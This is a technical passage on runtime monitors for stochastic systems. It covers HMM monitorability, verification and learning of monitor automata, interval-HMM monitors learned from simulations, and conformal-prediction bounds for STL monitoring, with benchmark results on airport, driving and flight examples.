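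*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) shows that an algorithm can decide whether a given finite system is monitorable, correcting the founding work on monitorability, which stated that none could. The paper reduces the problem to telling two HMMs apart from a single trace. It proves that this is possible exactly when some set of infinite traces has probability 1 under one HMM and 0 under the other, which an existing algorithm can test in polynomial time. It also constructs the monitors. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error probability, so reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent doubles it. One of the monitors raises an alarm on faulty runs with probability 1 and, with probability at least 1 − ε, never raises one on a sound run.

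Related problems vary widely in difficulty. A stricter version of monitorability is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bollig proves that the counterpart without probabilities is decidable. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer (2018) let the monitor skip observations and try to minimize the expected number it makes. They prove an undecidability result for hidden chains. If every output reveals the state, however, simple optimal monitors exist, and they do not depend on the exact transition probabilities.

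Accuracy over whole runs does not account for when the monitor raises its alarm. The car on the winter road eventually leaves the road with probability 1, so a monitor that raised its alarm at the first reading would be right about almost every run but useless to the driver. The definition of van der Maas and Junges avoids this problem because it evaluates the monitor's response after each reading.

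### Searching all traces for a mistake

Van der Maas and Junges check an automaton by searching for a trace on which it misses an alarm. Their method turns the choice of a trace into the choice of a policy. Automaton B shows how the method works.

The first step combines the HMM and the automaton into a single model, the product, in which each state pairs an HMM state with an automaton state. From a dry stretch with the automaton in state 1, the product moves to ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10. In both cases the automaton moves to state 2. The state at the end of a path therefore shows both where the car is and whether the automaton is silent.

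The second step unrolls the product up to the horizon and adds the end states "failure" and "no failure", as for a single trace. A path continues to these end states only if it ends where the automaton raises no alarm. If the automaton raises an alarm there, the path cannot be a missed alarm, so the construction sends it back to the start.

In the third step, a policy chooses the next reading at each point, and the restart method sends the probability of all other readings back to the start. If the car is on ice and the policy chooses "icy", the model moves to ice with probability 1/4, off the road with probability 1/4 and back to the start with probability 1/2. A policy that chooses "icy" twice reaches "failure" with probability 13/22, which is the risk of the trace dry, icy, icy.

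However, an unrestricted policy could inflate the risk by naming different readings in different hidden states. Suppose it names "dry" when the car is on ice and "icy" when the car has already left the road. Every attempt in which the car is on ice then returns to the start, either at once or because automaton B raises its alarm after the "dry" reading. Only attempts in which the car slid off the road at the first step remain, so the policy reaches "failure" with probability 1, which is higher than the risk of any trace.

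A coloured MDP rules this out by assigning a colour to each state and requiring a policy to choose the same action in all states of one colour. Van der Maas and Junges give all states at the same time step the same colour, so every permitted policy corresponds to exactly one trace. An extra initial choice sets the length of the trace, which covers traces shorter than the horizon. To look for false alarms, the method keeps the paths on which the automaton raises its alarm and searches for a trace with a high probability of "no failure".

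The program PAYNT, a tool for finding policies in coloured MDPs, carries out the search. One of its methods, which Češka and colleagues describe, is abstraction refinement. It first ignores the colours and computes the best unrestricted policy. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the policy's value is below the threshold, no trace is a missed alarm, and one calculation has dealt with all of them.
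- If the value reaches the threshold and the policy respects the colours, the policy spells out a missed alarm.
- If the value reaches the threshold but the policy breaks the colour rule, the program picks a colour where this happens and splits the problem in two. Each half forbids one of the conflicting actions in all states of that colour.

For automaton B, the unrestricted policy has value 1 but chooses two different readings at the second step, so the program splits the problem there. If the policy must choose "dry" in every state at that step, every path returns to the start, the value is 0, and the program discards this half. If it must choose "icy", the value is 13/22 and the policy respects the colours, so the program has found the missed alarm.

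### Learning an automaton from its mistakes

The same check can also help construct a monitor. Van der Maas and Junges use L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from two kinds of query. They answer membership queries (should the monitor raise an alarm on this trace?) by forward filtering, comparing the trace's risk with a learning threshold between λ_s and λ_u. They answer equivalence queries (is the proposed automaton correct?) with the verifier, which returns a trace on which the automaton fails if it is wrong.

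On the icy road, the learner might begin with the traces "dry" and "dry, icy". Both call for silence, so it proposes an automaton that never raises an alarm. The verifier returns dry, icy, icy as a counterexample. Adding "icy" thus makes the second trace unsafe but leaves the first one safe, so the learner has to give the two traces separate states. Leaving aside traces that the car cannot produce, this leads to the three states of automaton A. (L* needs an answer even for impossible traces and for those beyond the horizon. Van der Maas and Junges count both as safe, and call this choice arbitrary for the impossible ones.)

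Early proposals tend to contain many mistakes, and random sampling often finds them faster than verification does. The program therefore tests each proposal on up to 200 sampled traces before verifying it. An earlier framework, from Junges, Seshia and Torfah's *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, also covers MDPs. According to van der Maas and Junges, it relies on sampling for its equivalence queries, so its guarantees are much weaker.

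### Why the check is hard

Deciding whether an automaton is a correct monitor is coNP-complete when the horizon is written in unary. A single misclassified trace proves that an automaton is wrong, and forward filtering can confirm the error quickly, but no comparably short proof of correctness is known in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for the check exists only if P = NP.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in an HMM. The puzzle is to choose truth values that satisfy all m clauses in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The readings of a trace spell out the truth values. The HMM picks one clause at random at the start, which the readings do not reveal, and ends in the dangerous state exactly if the chosen values satisfy that clause. The risk of a trace is therefore the number of satisfied clauses divided by m, so a trace with risk 1 exists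 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The encoding also shows that even approximating the highest risk of any trace is hard. By a theorem Johan Håstad published in 2001, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a solution from those in which no choice satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. An algorithm that could always estimate the highest risk to within 5 per cent would make this distinction.

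These results concern the worst case and affect only the work at design time. The finished automaton still needs only one lookup per reading. If the verifier runs out of time, it leaves the engineer without a proof but does not wrongly report that the automaton is correct.

### How large a monitor the method can handle

Van der Maas and Junges tested their program, ToVer, on versions of the airport, refuel and evade problems that are much smaller than those in the 2021 experiments. They added, among others, an HMM based on the game Snakes and Ladders. With both thresholds at 0.3, these are some of the automata that ToVer proved correct, with the time for each half of the proof:

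| Model | HMM states | Possible readings | Automaton states | Horizon | No missed alarms | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 132 | 72 | 31 | 10 | 6 s | 6 s |
| Evade | 385 | 325 | 288 | 9 | 80 s | 79 s |
| Airport | 128 | 32 | 394 | 10 | 1,257 s | 470 s |
| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 4 | 489 | 16 | 1,439 s | 4,854 s |

Van der Maas and Junges describe the refuel automaton as proved correct on 10^22 traces. This is probably an overcount, since 72 possible readings over at most ten steps allow fewer than 4 × 10^18 different traces. Either way, there are too many to check one by one.

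Finding a mistake usually takes less time than proving that there is none. On the same airport model, ToVer took 2 seconds to find a missed alarm in an early automaton with 23 states, and 59 seconds to find one in a later automaton with 203 states. The horizon affects the running time more than the size of the model does. For the icy road, with a three-state HMM and a two-state automaton, ruling out false alarms took at most a second with a horizon of 10 and 1,246 seconds with a horizon of 25.

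To test whether verification was worth this effort, van der Maas and Junges also ran the learner with sampling alone, using up to 100,000 traces per equivalence query. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms. A monitor that passes 100,000 random tests probably misclassifies no more than about 3 traces in 100,000, weighted by how often they occur. Any remaining errors are therefore on rare traces, but a monitor is meant to catch situations that are rare and dangerous.

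Some learning runs timed out. Among those that finished, neither version was consistently faster, but ToVer's monitors were mostly at least 1.5 times smaller. Using separate thresholds of 0.1 and 0.35 made its monitors another two to five times smaller. On some models, this also made learning faster than with sampling alone, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

For most models, PAYNT accounts for nearly all of the running time because it solves a new MDP after every split. In 2026, Češka and colleagues replaced the restarts in these MDPs with their loop-free total-reward method. They tested it on two coloured MDPs from the airport problem that encode the search for missed alarms, with about 10^12 and 10^14 permitted policies. In floating-point arithmetic, the new method took 58 and 21 seconds, while the restart method did not finish either within 15 minutes. On the first problem, the new method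 solved 4,726 MDPs per second against 3,329 for the restart method, which explains only part of the difference. The restart method also found different policies, which led to different splits.

A proof of correctness requires exact arithmetic, which van der Maas and Junges had used from the start. With exact arithmetic, the new method was about three times faster on the first problem (204 seconds against 631) and nine times faster on the second (39 seconds against 361).

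## A monitor whose model is learned from simulation runs

A proof that an automaton is a correct monitor holds only for the HMM it started from, and an engineer had to supply that HMM's probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probabilities from simulation runs, record how uncertain each estimate is, and build a monitor that allows for the uncertainty. In the runway example, the simulator determines how often controllers tell a vehicle to wait, so if its designers guessed that frequency wrongly, the monitor will be built on the wrong frequency.

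### The best estimate the observations allow

Skurka and colleagues measure a learned monitor against an ideal monitor, which they define as the function from traces to risk estimates with the smallest mean squared error. Write M(τ) for the monitor's estimate on a trace τ, r for the state risk at the end of the hidden path, and R(τ) for the trace risk, which is the expected value of r given τ. The average squared error on the trace then splits into two parts:

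E[(M(τ) − r)² | τ] = (M(τ) − R(τ))² + Var(r | τ).

The monitor affects only the first part, which is zero when M(τ) equals R(τ). Forward filtering computes R(τ) for a known HMM, so it is already the ideal monitor.

The second part is irreducible error. On the icy road with a horizon of zero, 13 of every 22 cars with the trace dry, icy, icy have left the road and 9 are still on it. The ideal monitor reports 13/22, which gives the lowest possible average squared error, 13/22 · 9/22, or about 0.24. The monitor has to respond to all 22 cars in the same way, so an alarm is unnecessary for 9 of them and silence is wrong for the other 13. Whenever a safe path and an unsafe path produce the same trace, every monitor errs on one of them. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines faults as unpredictable in the same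 situation, when a run on the brink of a fault has the same observations as a normal run that is not bound to fail.

The total variation distance, which Kiefer and Sistla use to compare two HMMs, quantifies such errors. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two HMMs give to any one set of traces. If the distance between a faulty and a sound system is d, the probability of missing the fault and the probability of a false alarm add up to at least 1 − d. For the warning light that comes on once, with probability 0.9 in a faulty car and 0.2 in a sound one, d is 0.7, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.3. A monitor that raises an alarm exactly when the light comes on achieves this minimum, with 0.1 for a missed fault and 0.2 for a false alarm, so only a better sensor could reduce the total.

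A monitor is cautious if its risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's on every trace. At a given threshold, it therefore raises an alarm whenever the ideal monitor does. It can still miss a path that ends in failure, because the ideal monitor can too. A monitor that always reports a risk of 1 is cautious but useless, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor whose estimates differ least, on average, from the ideal monitor's.

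### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval HMM gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. It stands for the set of all ordinary HMMs whose probabilities lie within the bounds. The monitor computes the trace risk for the worst HMM in this set:

M(τ) = max over H in the set of R_H(τ).

If the set contains the true HMM, the monitor takes the maximum over values that include the true risk. Its result is therefore never below the true risk, so the monitor is cautious on every trace.

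Skurka and colleagues illustrate this with three states. The system starts in state s0, which produces the observation "blue". It moves to s1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to s2, the state to avoid, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Both s1 and s2 produce "orange". With a horizon of one step, the state risk is 0 in s1, since the system cannot get from there to s2 in one step, and 1 in s2. Suppose the trace is blue, orange. If the probability of moving to s2 is p, the belief in s2 is also p, because "orange" does not distinguish the two states. The trace risk is

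(1 − p) · 0 + p · 1 = p.

The risk therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor reports 0.3. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the monitor would raise an alarm, although the true risk may be only 0.1.

To compute the maximum for longer traces, the program lets an adversary choose among the extreme probabilities that each set of intervals allows. In s0, the adversary picks either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1. This turns the interval HMM into an MDP, so the unrolling algorithm from the runway problem can compute the maximum in polynomial time.

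Unrolling makes the monitor somewhat more cautious, because it gives each state a separate copy at each time step and the adversary can choose different probabilities in each copy. Suppose the system moves with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each of two successive steps, the observations carry no information, and the danger arises only if the system stays put at the first step and moves at the second. The adversary can choose 0.1 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27. If the probability must be the same at both steps, the highest possible risk is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21.

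### Learning the intervals from counts

The learner needs simulation runs that record the hidden states as well as the observations. It counts how often each state i occurs (N) and how often state j comes next (k). It starts with an interval that excludes almost nothing, such as 0.0001 to 0.9999, and moves both bounds towards the observed frequency k/N:

new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N).

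The strength n is the number of samples the old interval counts for. The rule comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, starts with two strengths, 5 and 10. They use the higher strength when the new frequencies fall within the current intervals. When a frequency falls outside its interval, they use the lower strength to update the bound it contradicts, so the new data count for more. Both strengths grow by N after each update.

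Suppose the simulator moves to s2 on 20 of its 100 visits to s0. The new lower bound is (10 · 0.0001 + 20)/110, or about 0.18, and the new upper bound is (10 · 0.9999 + 20)/110, or about 0.27.

The monitor is certain to be cautious only if these intervals contain the true probabilities, and the update rule does not guarantee that. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) say so in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, although they add that the intervals have held up in experiments. The intervals become less reliable as the number of visits N grows, because their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 visits to s0, the interval is about 0.001 wide, but for a true probability of 0.2 the frequency is typically off by 0.004. The upper bound then falls below the true probability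 about 40 per cent of the time. The shortfall is small, and Suilen and colleagues point out that later data correct such errors, but a monitor in use before then may underestimate the risk.

Suilen and colleagues also implement an alternative with a guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true probability lies within

δ = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 visits and γ = 0.01, δ is about 0.016, so this interval is over thirty times as wide as the other one. To cover every transition in a model at once, the learner has to divide the permitted error among them, which widens the intervals further. Skurka and colleagues chose the narrower intervals, so the evidence that their monitors are cautious after a finite number of runs comes from experiments.

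They prove that the intervals converge to the exact probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity, and that the monitor converges to the ideal one. The theorem assumes that the learned model has the same states as the true HMM, and it does not give a sufficient number of runs. The method also requires a list of the possible transitions, which an engineer derives from knowledge such as the laws of motion.

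### Running more simulations where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary simulation produces little data about rare states, so their intervals stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore use the monitor's uncertainty to direct the sampling. For each test trace, the program computes the smallest and largest risk over all HMMs within the intervals. In the three-state example, the trace "blue, orange" has a risk interval from 0.1 to 0.3, a width of 0.2. Learning stops when the average width over the test traces falls below a chosen limit (0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 in the experiments).

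Until then, the program works on the traces with wide risk intervals. In the basic version, which Skurka and colleagues describe in their technical report, it cuts each of these traces off at evenly spaced points. For each shortened trace, it samples hidden states that the system could be in, according to the current model. It then starts new simulations from those states and adds the results to the counts. Choosing the starting states does not distort the transition counts, because in a Markov model the next state depends only on the present one. But the method needs a simulator that can start in any state, so a recording of real traffic is not enough.

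The benefit of directed sampling varied between models. On a version of the evade problem, it reduced the average difference between the learned and ideal monitors from 0.075 to 0.047. It needed about two thirds as many simulated states to match the final result of undirected sampling. On a small airport model, the difference fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

### How the learned monitors performed

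Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two model-free monitors, which learn to map traces to risk estimates without building a Markov model. One is a regression model from the scikit-learn library. The other, from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021), combines neural networks with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to give predictions a stated coverage. Both used as many samples as the interval learner did in its largest run. The benchmarks were versions of the airport and evade problems and the game Snakes and Ladders, with 101 to 21,520 states. Each method ran ten times on each benchmark, usually with 500 test traces.

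Skurka and colleagues plotted the rates of missed alarms and false alarms for every alarm threshold from 0 to 1. These rates must refer to the danger on the hidden path, because the ideal monitor would have no errors if they referred to the trace risk. The table gives the area under each curve, with missed alarms first. In the "coarse" models, the learner did not receive some of the state variables.

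| Monitor | Airport, 1,170 states | Airport, coarse | Snakes and Ladders, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.689 / 0.043 |
| Interval HMM | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.671 / 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.866 / 0.063 |
| Conformal | 0.383 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.591 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

The area of 0.725 is the ideal monitor's missed-alarm rate averaged over all thresholds, including 0.9 and 0.99, at which almost any monitor raises no alarm. A designer of an airport system would choose one low threshold, at which the monitor could miss far fewer than 72.5 per cent of dangers.

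If each run counts as dangerous or harmless regardless of the threshold, both areas can be calculated from the average reported risks. A monitor that reports a risk of 0.3 on a dangerous run raises no alarm at thresholds above 0.3, which make up 70 per cent of the range. The missed-alarm area is therefore 1 minus the average risk reported on dangerous runs, and the false-alarm area is the average risk reported on harmless runs. On the full airport model, the ideal monitor reports an average risk of 0.275 on dangerous runs and 0.164 on harmless ones. The interval monitor's averages are slightly higher, at 0.287 and 0.174, as expected from a cautious monitor that is close to the ideal.

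The conformal monitor has by far the smallest missed-alarm areas because it reports high risks on all kinds of runs. On the full airport model, its averages are 0.617 for dangerous runs and 0.503 for harmless ones. This gap of 0.11 is as large as the ideal monitor's, so one can't tell from the areas whether the conformal monitor would still do badly with a higher threshold. That would require comparing the monitors' false-alarm rates at the same missed-alarm rate. But on the coarse Snakes and Ladders model, its averages are 0.494 and 0.493, so its estimates hardly distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones.

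Skurka and colleagues also tested whether the intervals were useful by learning an ordinary HMM from the observed frequencies alone. On an evade model with 1,001 states, this HMM's areas were almost identical to the ideal monitor's (0.761 and 0.171, against 0.761 and 0.170). The interval monitor's were further away, at 0.706 and 0.214. But the ordinary HMM underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, usually by a little, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it.

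The underestimates were much larger on a benchmark that Skurka and colleagues designed for the purpose. It has 15 sections that are increasingly unlikely to occur in a simulation, and a different trace leads into each one. The ordinary HMM had learned the probabilities in the rare sections from very few samples and rated some highly dangerous traces as low-risk. The interval monitor had wide intervals in those sections and overestimated the risk instead.

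The interval monitor's caution also makes it slower. On an evade model with 2,161 states and traces of 12 observations, the average time per verdict was 20 milliseconds for the interval monitor, 1.8 for the ordinary HMM, 1.6 for the conformal monitor and 0.003 for regression. Twenty milliseconds allows 50 verdicts per second, which is fast enough for many vehicles, but the time grows with the length of the trace. Skurka and colleagues did not try to optimise the speed.

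### Missing state variables and larger models

On the coarse Snakes and Ladders model, the interval monitor underestimated the risk on many traces. At some thresholds, it missed more alarms than the ideal monitor did. This is not visible in the table, where the interval monitor has the smaller missed-alarm area.

More data would not necessarily correct such errors. Suppose that a car slides off an icy stretch with probability 1/4 on open road and 1/2 on a bridge, that one icy stretch in five is on a bridge, and that a sensor detects each bridge in advance. If the learner's states have no variable for bridges, it treats all icy stretches alike, and its interval converges to 4/5 · 1/4 + 1/5 · 1/2 = 0.3. When the sensor detects a bridge, the ideal monitor would report 0.5. More runs narrow the learner's interval around the wrong value, and it stops sampling once its risk intervals are narrow.

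Skurka and colleagues report that no method learned a reasonable monitor for the largest benchmarks, an airport model with 10,760 states and a coarse version of one with 21,520 states. The smaller model has about half as many states as the smallest airport model in the 2021 experiments. Experiments on the full version of the larger model did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that the limit on the width of the risk intervals was too loose and that dangerous runs were too rare in the simulations.

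The second explanation matters for real systems. If we interpret the areas as average risks, the ideal monitor's figures imply that about 18 per cent of test runs on the small airport model were dangerous. Conflicts on a real runway are far rarer, so ordinary simulation would give a learner very few examples of them.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The interval learner had advantages over regression besides its algorithm. It was given the list of states and possible transitions, and it could choose where to start new simulations. The benchmarks were themselves Markov models, so on the full versions its model had exactly the right form. Regression had to infer all this structure from the traces. The coarse models remove only part of the advantage, since the learner still had the remaining state variables. Results on the coarse models are mixed. On Snakes and Ladders, the interval monitor's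 areas were much closer to the ideal than those of either model-free monitor. On the airport model, regression's areas were about as close as the interval monitor's, but regression erred towards missed alarms and the interval monitor towards false ones.

The conformal monitor was also not designed for this kind of problem. Cairoli and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy, so each state either leads to a violation within the time limit or does not. Under those conditions, their monitors predicted violations with over 99 per cent accuracy in most of six case studies. In the airport model, the same state can lead to a collision on one run and a safe landing on the next, so it has no single yes-or-no label. Skurka and colleagues attribute the poor results to this mismatch. One version of the conformal monitor also trains on hidden states, so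 access to them during training was not in itself an unfair advantage.

The comparison left out existing model-free methods for random dynamics. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) predicts a range for the robustness of an STL requirement. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) generates many possible futures with a diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators, and gives a separate range for each kind of manoeuvre, such as turning left or going straight. Both methods start from the system's current state, so on the runway they would first need an estimate of where the vehicle is. They also predict robustness instead of the probability of a violation, so a comparison would need a common measure.

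The regression baseline was weak for a different reason. The scikit-learn program fits a linear function, but the risk of a trace is rarely a linear function of its observations. Skurka and colleagues note that its error curves were too smooth to follow the ideal monitor's. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of it, could represent far more complicated functions. If its designers trained it to minimise squared error, its target would also be the ideal monitor, and it would not need a list of states. The experiments therefore support using the state space when an engineer has one, but they do not show how well a strong model-free monitor would perform.

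## Conformal prediction around a neural trajectory predictor

A recurrent neural network can learn to forecast a vehicle's motion from recorded trajectories, without the list of states and transitions that an interval HMM needs, but its forecasts come with no error bound. Conformal prediction derives one from the network's errors on trajectories that were not in its training data. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to build monitors for STL requirements. The error bound holds with a stated probability, called the coverage, regardless of the network's accuracy.

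### How held-out trajectories give an error bound

The designers split their recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network on the first. They cut off each calibration trajectory at the point where the monitor must decide, and the network forecasts the rest. The error is the robustness of the forecast trajectory minus the robustness of the real one, so it is positive when the forecast is too optimistic.

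Let k be the number of calibration trajectories and δ the allowed probability of failure. The error bound C is the p-th smallest calibration error, where

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration trajectories and an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, p is 200 · 0.95 = 190, so C is the 190th smallest error.

A counting argument justifies this rule. If a new run comes from the same source as the 199 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are sorted. With probability 190/200, or 95 per cent, it is among the 190 smallest, and therefore no larger than the 190th smallest calibration error. The argument requires only exchangeability, which Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, define as every ordering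 of the values being equally likely. It makes no assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors. Calibrating on training trajectories would break exchangeability, because a network usually makes smaller errors on data it has learned from.

Suppose that C is 2.5 and the network's forecast for a new run has a robustness of 3.2. Then, with a probability of 95 per cent, the true robustness is at least 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. Since 0.7 is positive, the monitor certifies that the run will satisfy the requirement. If the result is zero or negative, the monitor cannot certify the run, and a designer can treat this as an alarm. A worse network would have larger calibration errors and therefore a larger C. If C were 5, the guarantee would still be valid, but the monitor could not certify this run.

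The 95 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. With any one set of 199 trajectories, the coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about 1.5 percentage points. With several thousand trajectories the difference is only a few tenths of a point, so in practice designers calibrate once and keep the result.

The guarantee also covers only one decision per run. If a monitor issues ten such bounds during a flight, each with a failure probability of 5 per cent, at least one could fail on up to half of all flights. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a bound that holds at a randomly chosen time from one that holds at all times in an episode. One way to get the stronger guarantee is to score each calibration run by its largest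 error.

### Bounding the robustness or every predicted state

Lindemann and colleagues call the method described so far "direct" because it bounds the error in the robustness itself. Their indirect method bounds the distance between the predicted and true states at every future step, then computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory within those bounds.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the car ahead for the next three steps. The network predicts gaps of 9, 8 and 7.5 metres, and the error bounds are 0.5, 1 and 2 metres. The true gaps are then at least 8.5, 7 and 5.5 metres, so the robustness is at least 0.5. The engineer also learns that the third step is the critical one, which the direct method would not reveal.

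This extra information requires more data, because the bounds for all steps have to hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues use a union bound, by which the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. For a total failure probability of 5 per cent over 50 steps, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.1 per cent. The quantile rule then needs at least 999 calibration trajectories, since with fewer p would exceed k and the bound would be infinite. With exactly 999, the bound at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. The direct method needs only 19 trajectories for the same 5 per cent.

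Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) avoid the union bound in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. For each calibration trajectory, they divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step on a separate set of trajectories, and keep only the largest ratio. Each calibration trajectory then has a single score, so the quantile rule can use the full 5 per cent, and 19 calibration trajectories are again enough. Multiplying the resulting bound by each step's divisor gives bounds that hold at all steps together.

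The indirect method usually still gives a lower estimate of the robustness, because it assumes the worst permitted error at every step. However, designers can reuse the same state bounds for any rule over the same period. With the direct method, they must recompute the calibration errors for each new rule, although they don't have to retrain the network. Hoxha and colleagues take an intermediate approach, predicting the robustness of a fixed set of basic requirements that users can join with "and" and "or". "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values and "or" takes the larger. Neither operation can increase the worst error, so a bound on the worst error among the basic requirements also covers every combination.

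### The flight and driving experiments

Lindemann and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. Its altitude had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, forecast the altitude from earlier altitudes. They used 1,520 trajectories for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing.

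With an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, the direct method's error bound held on 96 of the 100 test runs. Neither method certified a run that later broke the rule. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. Its union bound split the 5 per cent evenly across 200 steps, allowing each a failure probability of 0.025 per cent. At that level, even with 5,680 trajectories, the quantile rule selects the largest calibration error at every step.

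In the second experiment, two learned controllers each steered a car round a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One was trained by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep the car in a safe region. The lane rule required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. Under the recovery rule, whenever the distance reached 1.25, the car had five seconds to begin a five-second stretch at 1.25 or less. Each controller had 700 training, 200 calibration and 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method, because with 200 calibration runs the indirect method could have covered at most ten future steps.

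| Controller and rule | Error bound held | Runs certified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, lane rule | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, lane rule | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, recovery rule | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, recovery rule | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The 92 is consistent with 95 per cent coverage, given chance variation. The last column shows four wrong certificates in 400 decisions. Whether that error rate is low depends on how many runs broke the rules. The monitor missed 2 per cent of violations if there were 200, but 40 per cent if there were ten.

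### A monitor that always reports "safe"

When violations are rare, a monitor built with conformal prediction can meet its coverage target and still miss all of them. Suppose a network forecasts a robustness of 3.2 for every run, and the true robustness is 3 on 99 per cent of runs and −1, a violation, on the rest. The error is then 0.2 on ordinary runs and 4.2 on violations. For 95 per cent coverage with 199 calibration runs, the monitor subtracts the 190th smallest calibration error from each forecast. About two of the calibration runs will be violations, and the 190th smallest error will be 0.2 unless there are at least ten. The monitor therefore reports a robustness of at least 3.0 on every run and never raises an alarm, although its bound holds on 99 per cent of runs.

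The guarantee limits how often two things happen together, namely that the monitor certifies a run and the run violates the requirement:

Pr(certified and violated) ≤ δ.

The monitor misses at most a share δ / Pr(violated) of the violations. If δ is 5 per cent and the probability of a violation is 1 per cent, this limit is 5, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. Lowering δ to 0.1 per cent reduces the limit to a tenth, but even the direct method then needs at least 999 calibration runs.

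The share of certificates that are wrong is at most δ / Pr(certified). If δ = 5 per cent and the monitor certifies only 10 per cent of runs, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average, which statisticians call marginal coverage.

Coverage is also averaged over driving conditions. If 90 per cent of runs are on dry roads, where coverage is 99 per cent, and the rest are on ice, where it is 59 per cent, the overall coverage is 95 per cent. A driver on ice would want a guarantee that holds on ice. Ideally, the coverage would hold in every situation. This is called conditional coverage, and no method can guarantee it from finite data without further assumptions.

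Designers can at least look for situations in which the coverage is too low. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict from the situation whether the bound will hold. If the coverage were 95 per cent everywhere, no classifier could do better than answering "95 per cent" every time. One that does better on new data has found situations in which the coverage differs from 95 per cent. If the classifier finds none, such situations may still exist, and a stronger classifier might find them.

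### Separate bounds for each manoeuvre

Coverage cannot be guaranteed in every situation, but a designer can guarantee it for a few groups of situations by calibrating each group separately. The diffusion-model monitor of Cairoli and colleagues calibrates each manoeuvre separately. In one of their examples, a car approaches a crossroads where it may go straight or turn left but not right. A single interval covering all three manoeuvres runs from clearly negative to clearly positive robustness, so it gives the driver no guidance.

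Their monitor sorts its generated futures by manoeuvre and, for each manoeuvre, takes the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of the robustness values. It then widens or narrows this range using calibration runs in which the car made the same manoeuvre. The resulting interval contains the actual robustness value in 90 per cent of runs with that manoeuvre, so accurate forecasts of left turns can no longer compensate for poor forecasts of right turns.

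In the crossroads test, the total width of the intervals fell from 15.4 to 7.4, and the monitor always identified the right turn as unsafe. Under a different rule, which required keeping away from another car, all three manoeuvres were safe. The separate intervals were 18 per cent wider in total than the single one, but they showed which manoeuvre had the highest robustness and was therefore safest. In a navigation task with four routes, two of them rare, some intervals were infinitely wide because the rare routes had too few examples. Measured coverage for individual manoeuvres and routes ranged from 86.2 to 99.7 per cent.

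Calibrating by manoeuvre does not prevent a monitor from always reporting "safe". If 1 per cent of left turns end in a violation, the interval for left turns can exclude all the violations and still reach its target of 90 per cent coverage.

### Calibrating on the unsafe runs

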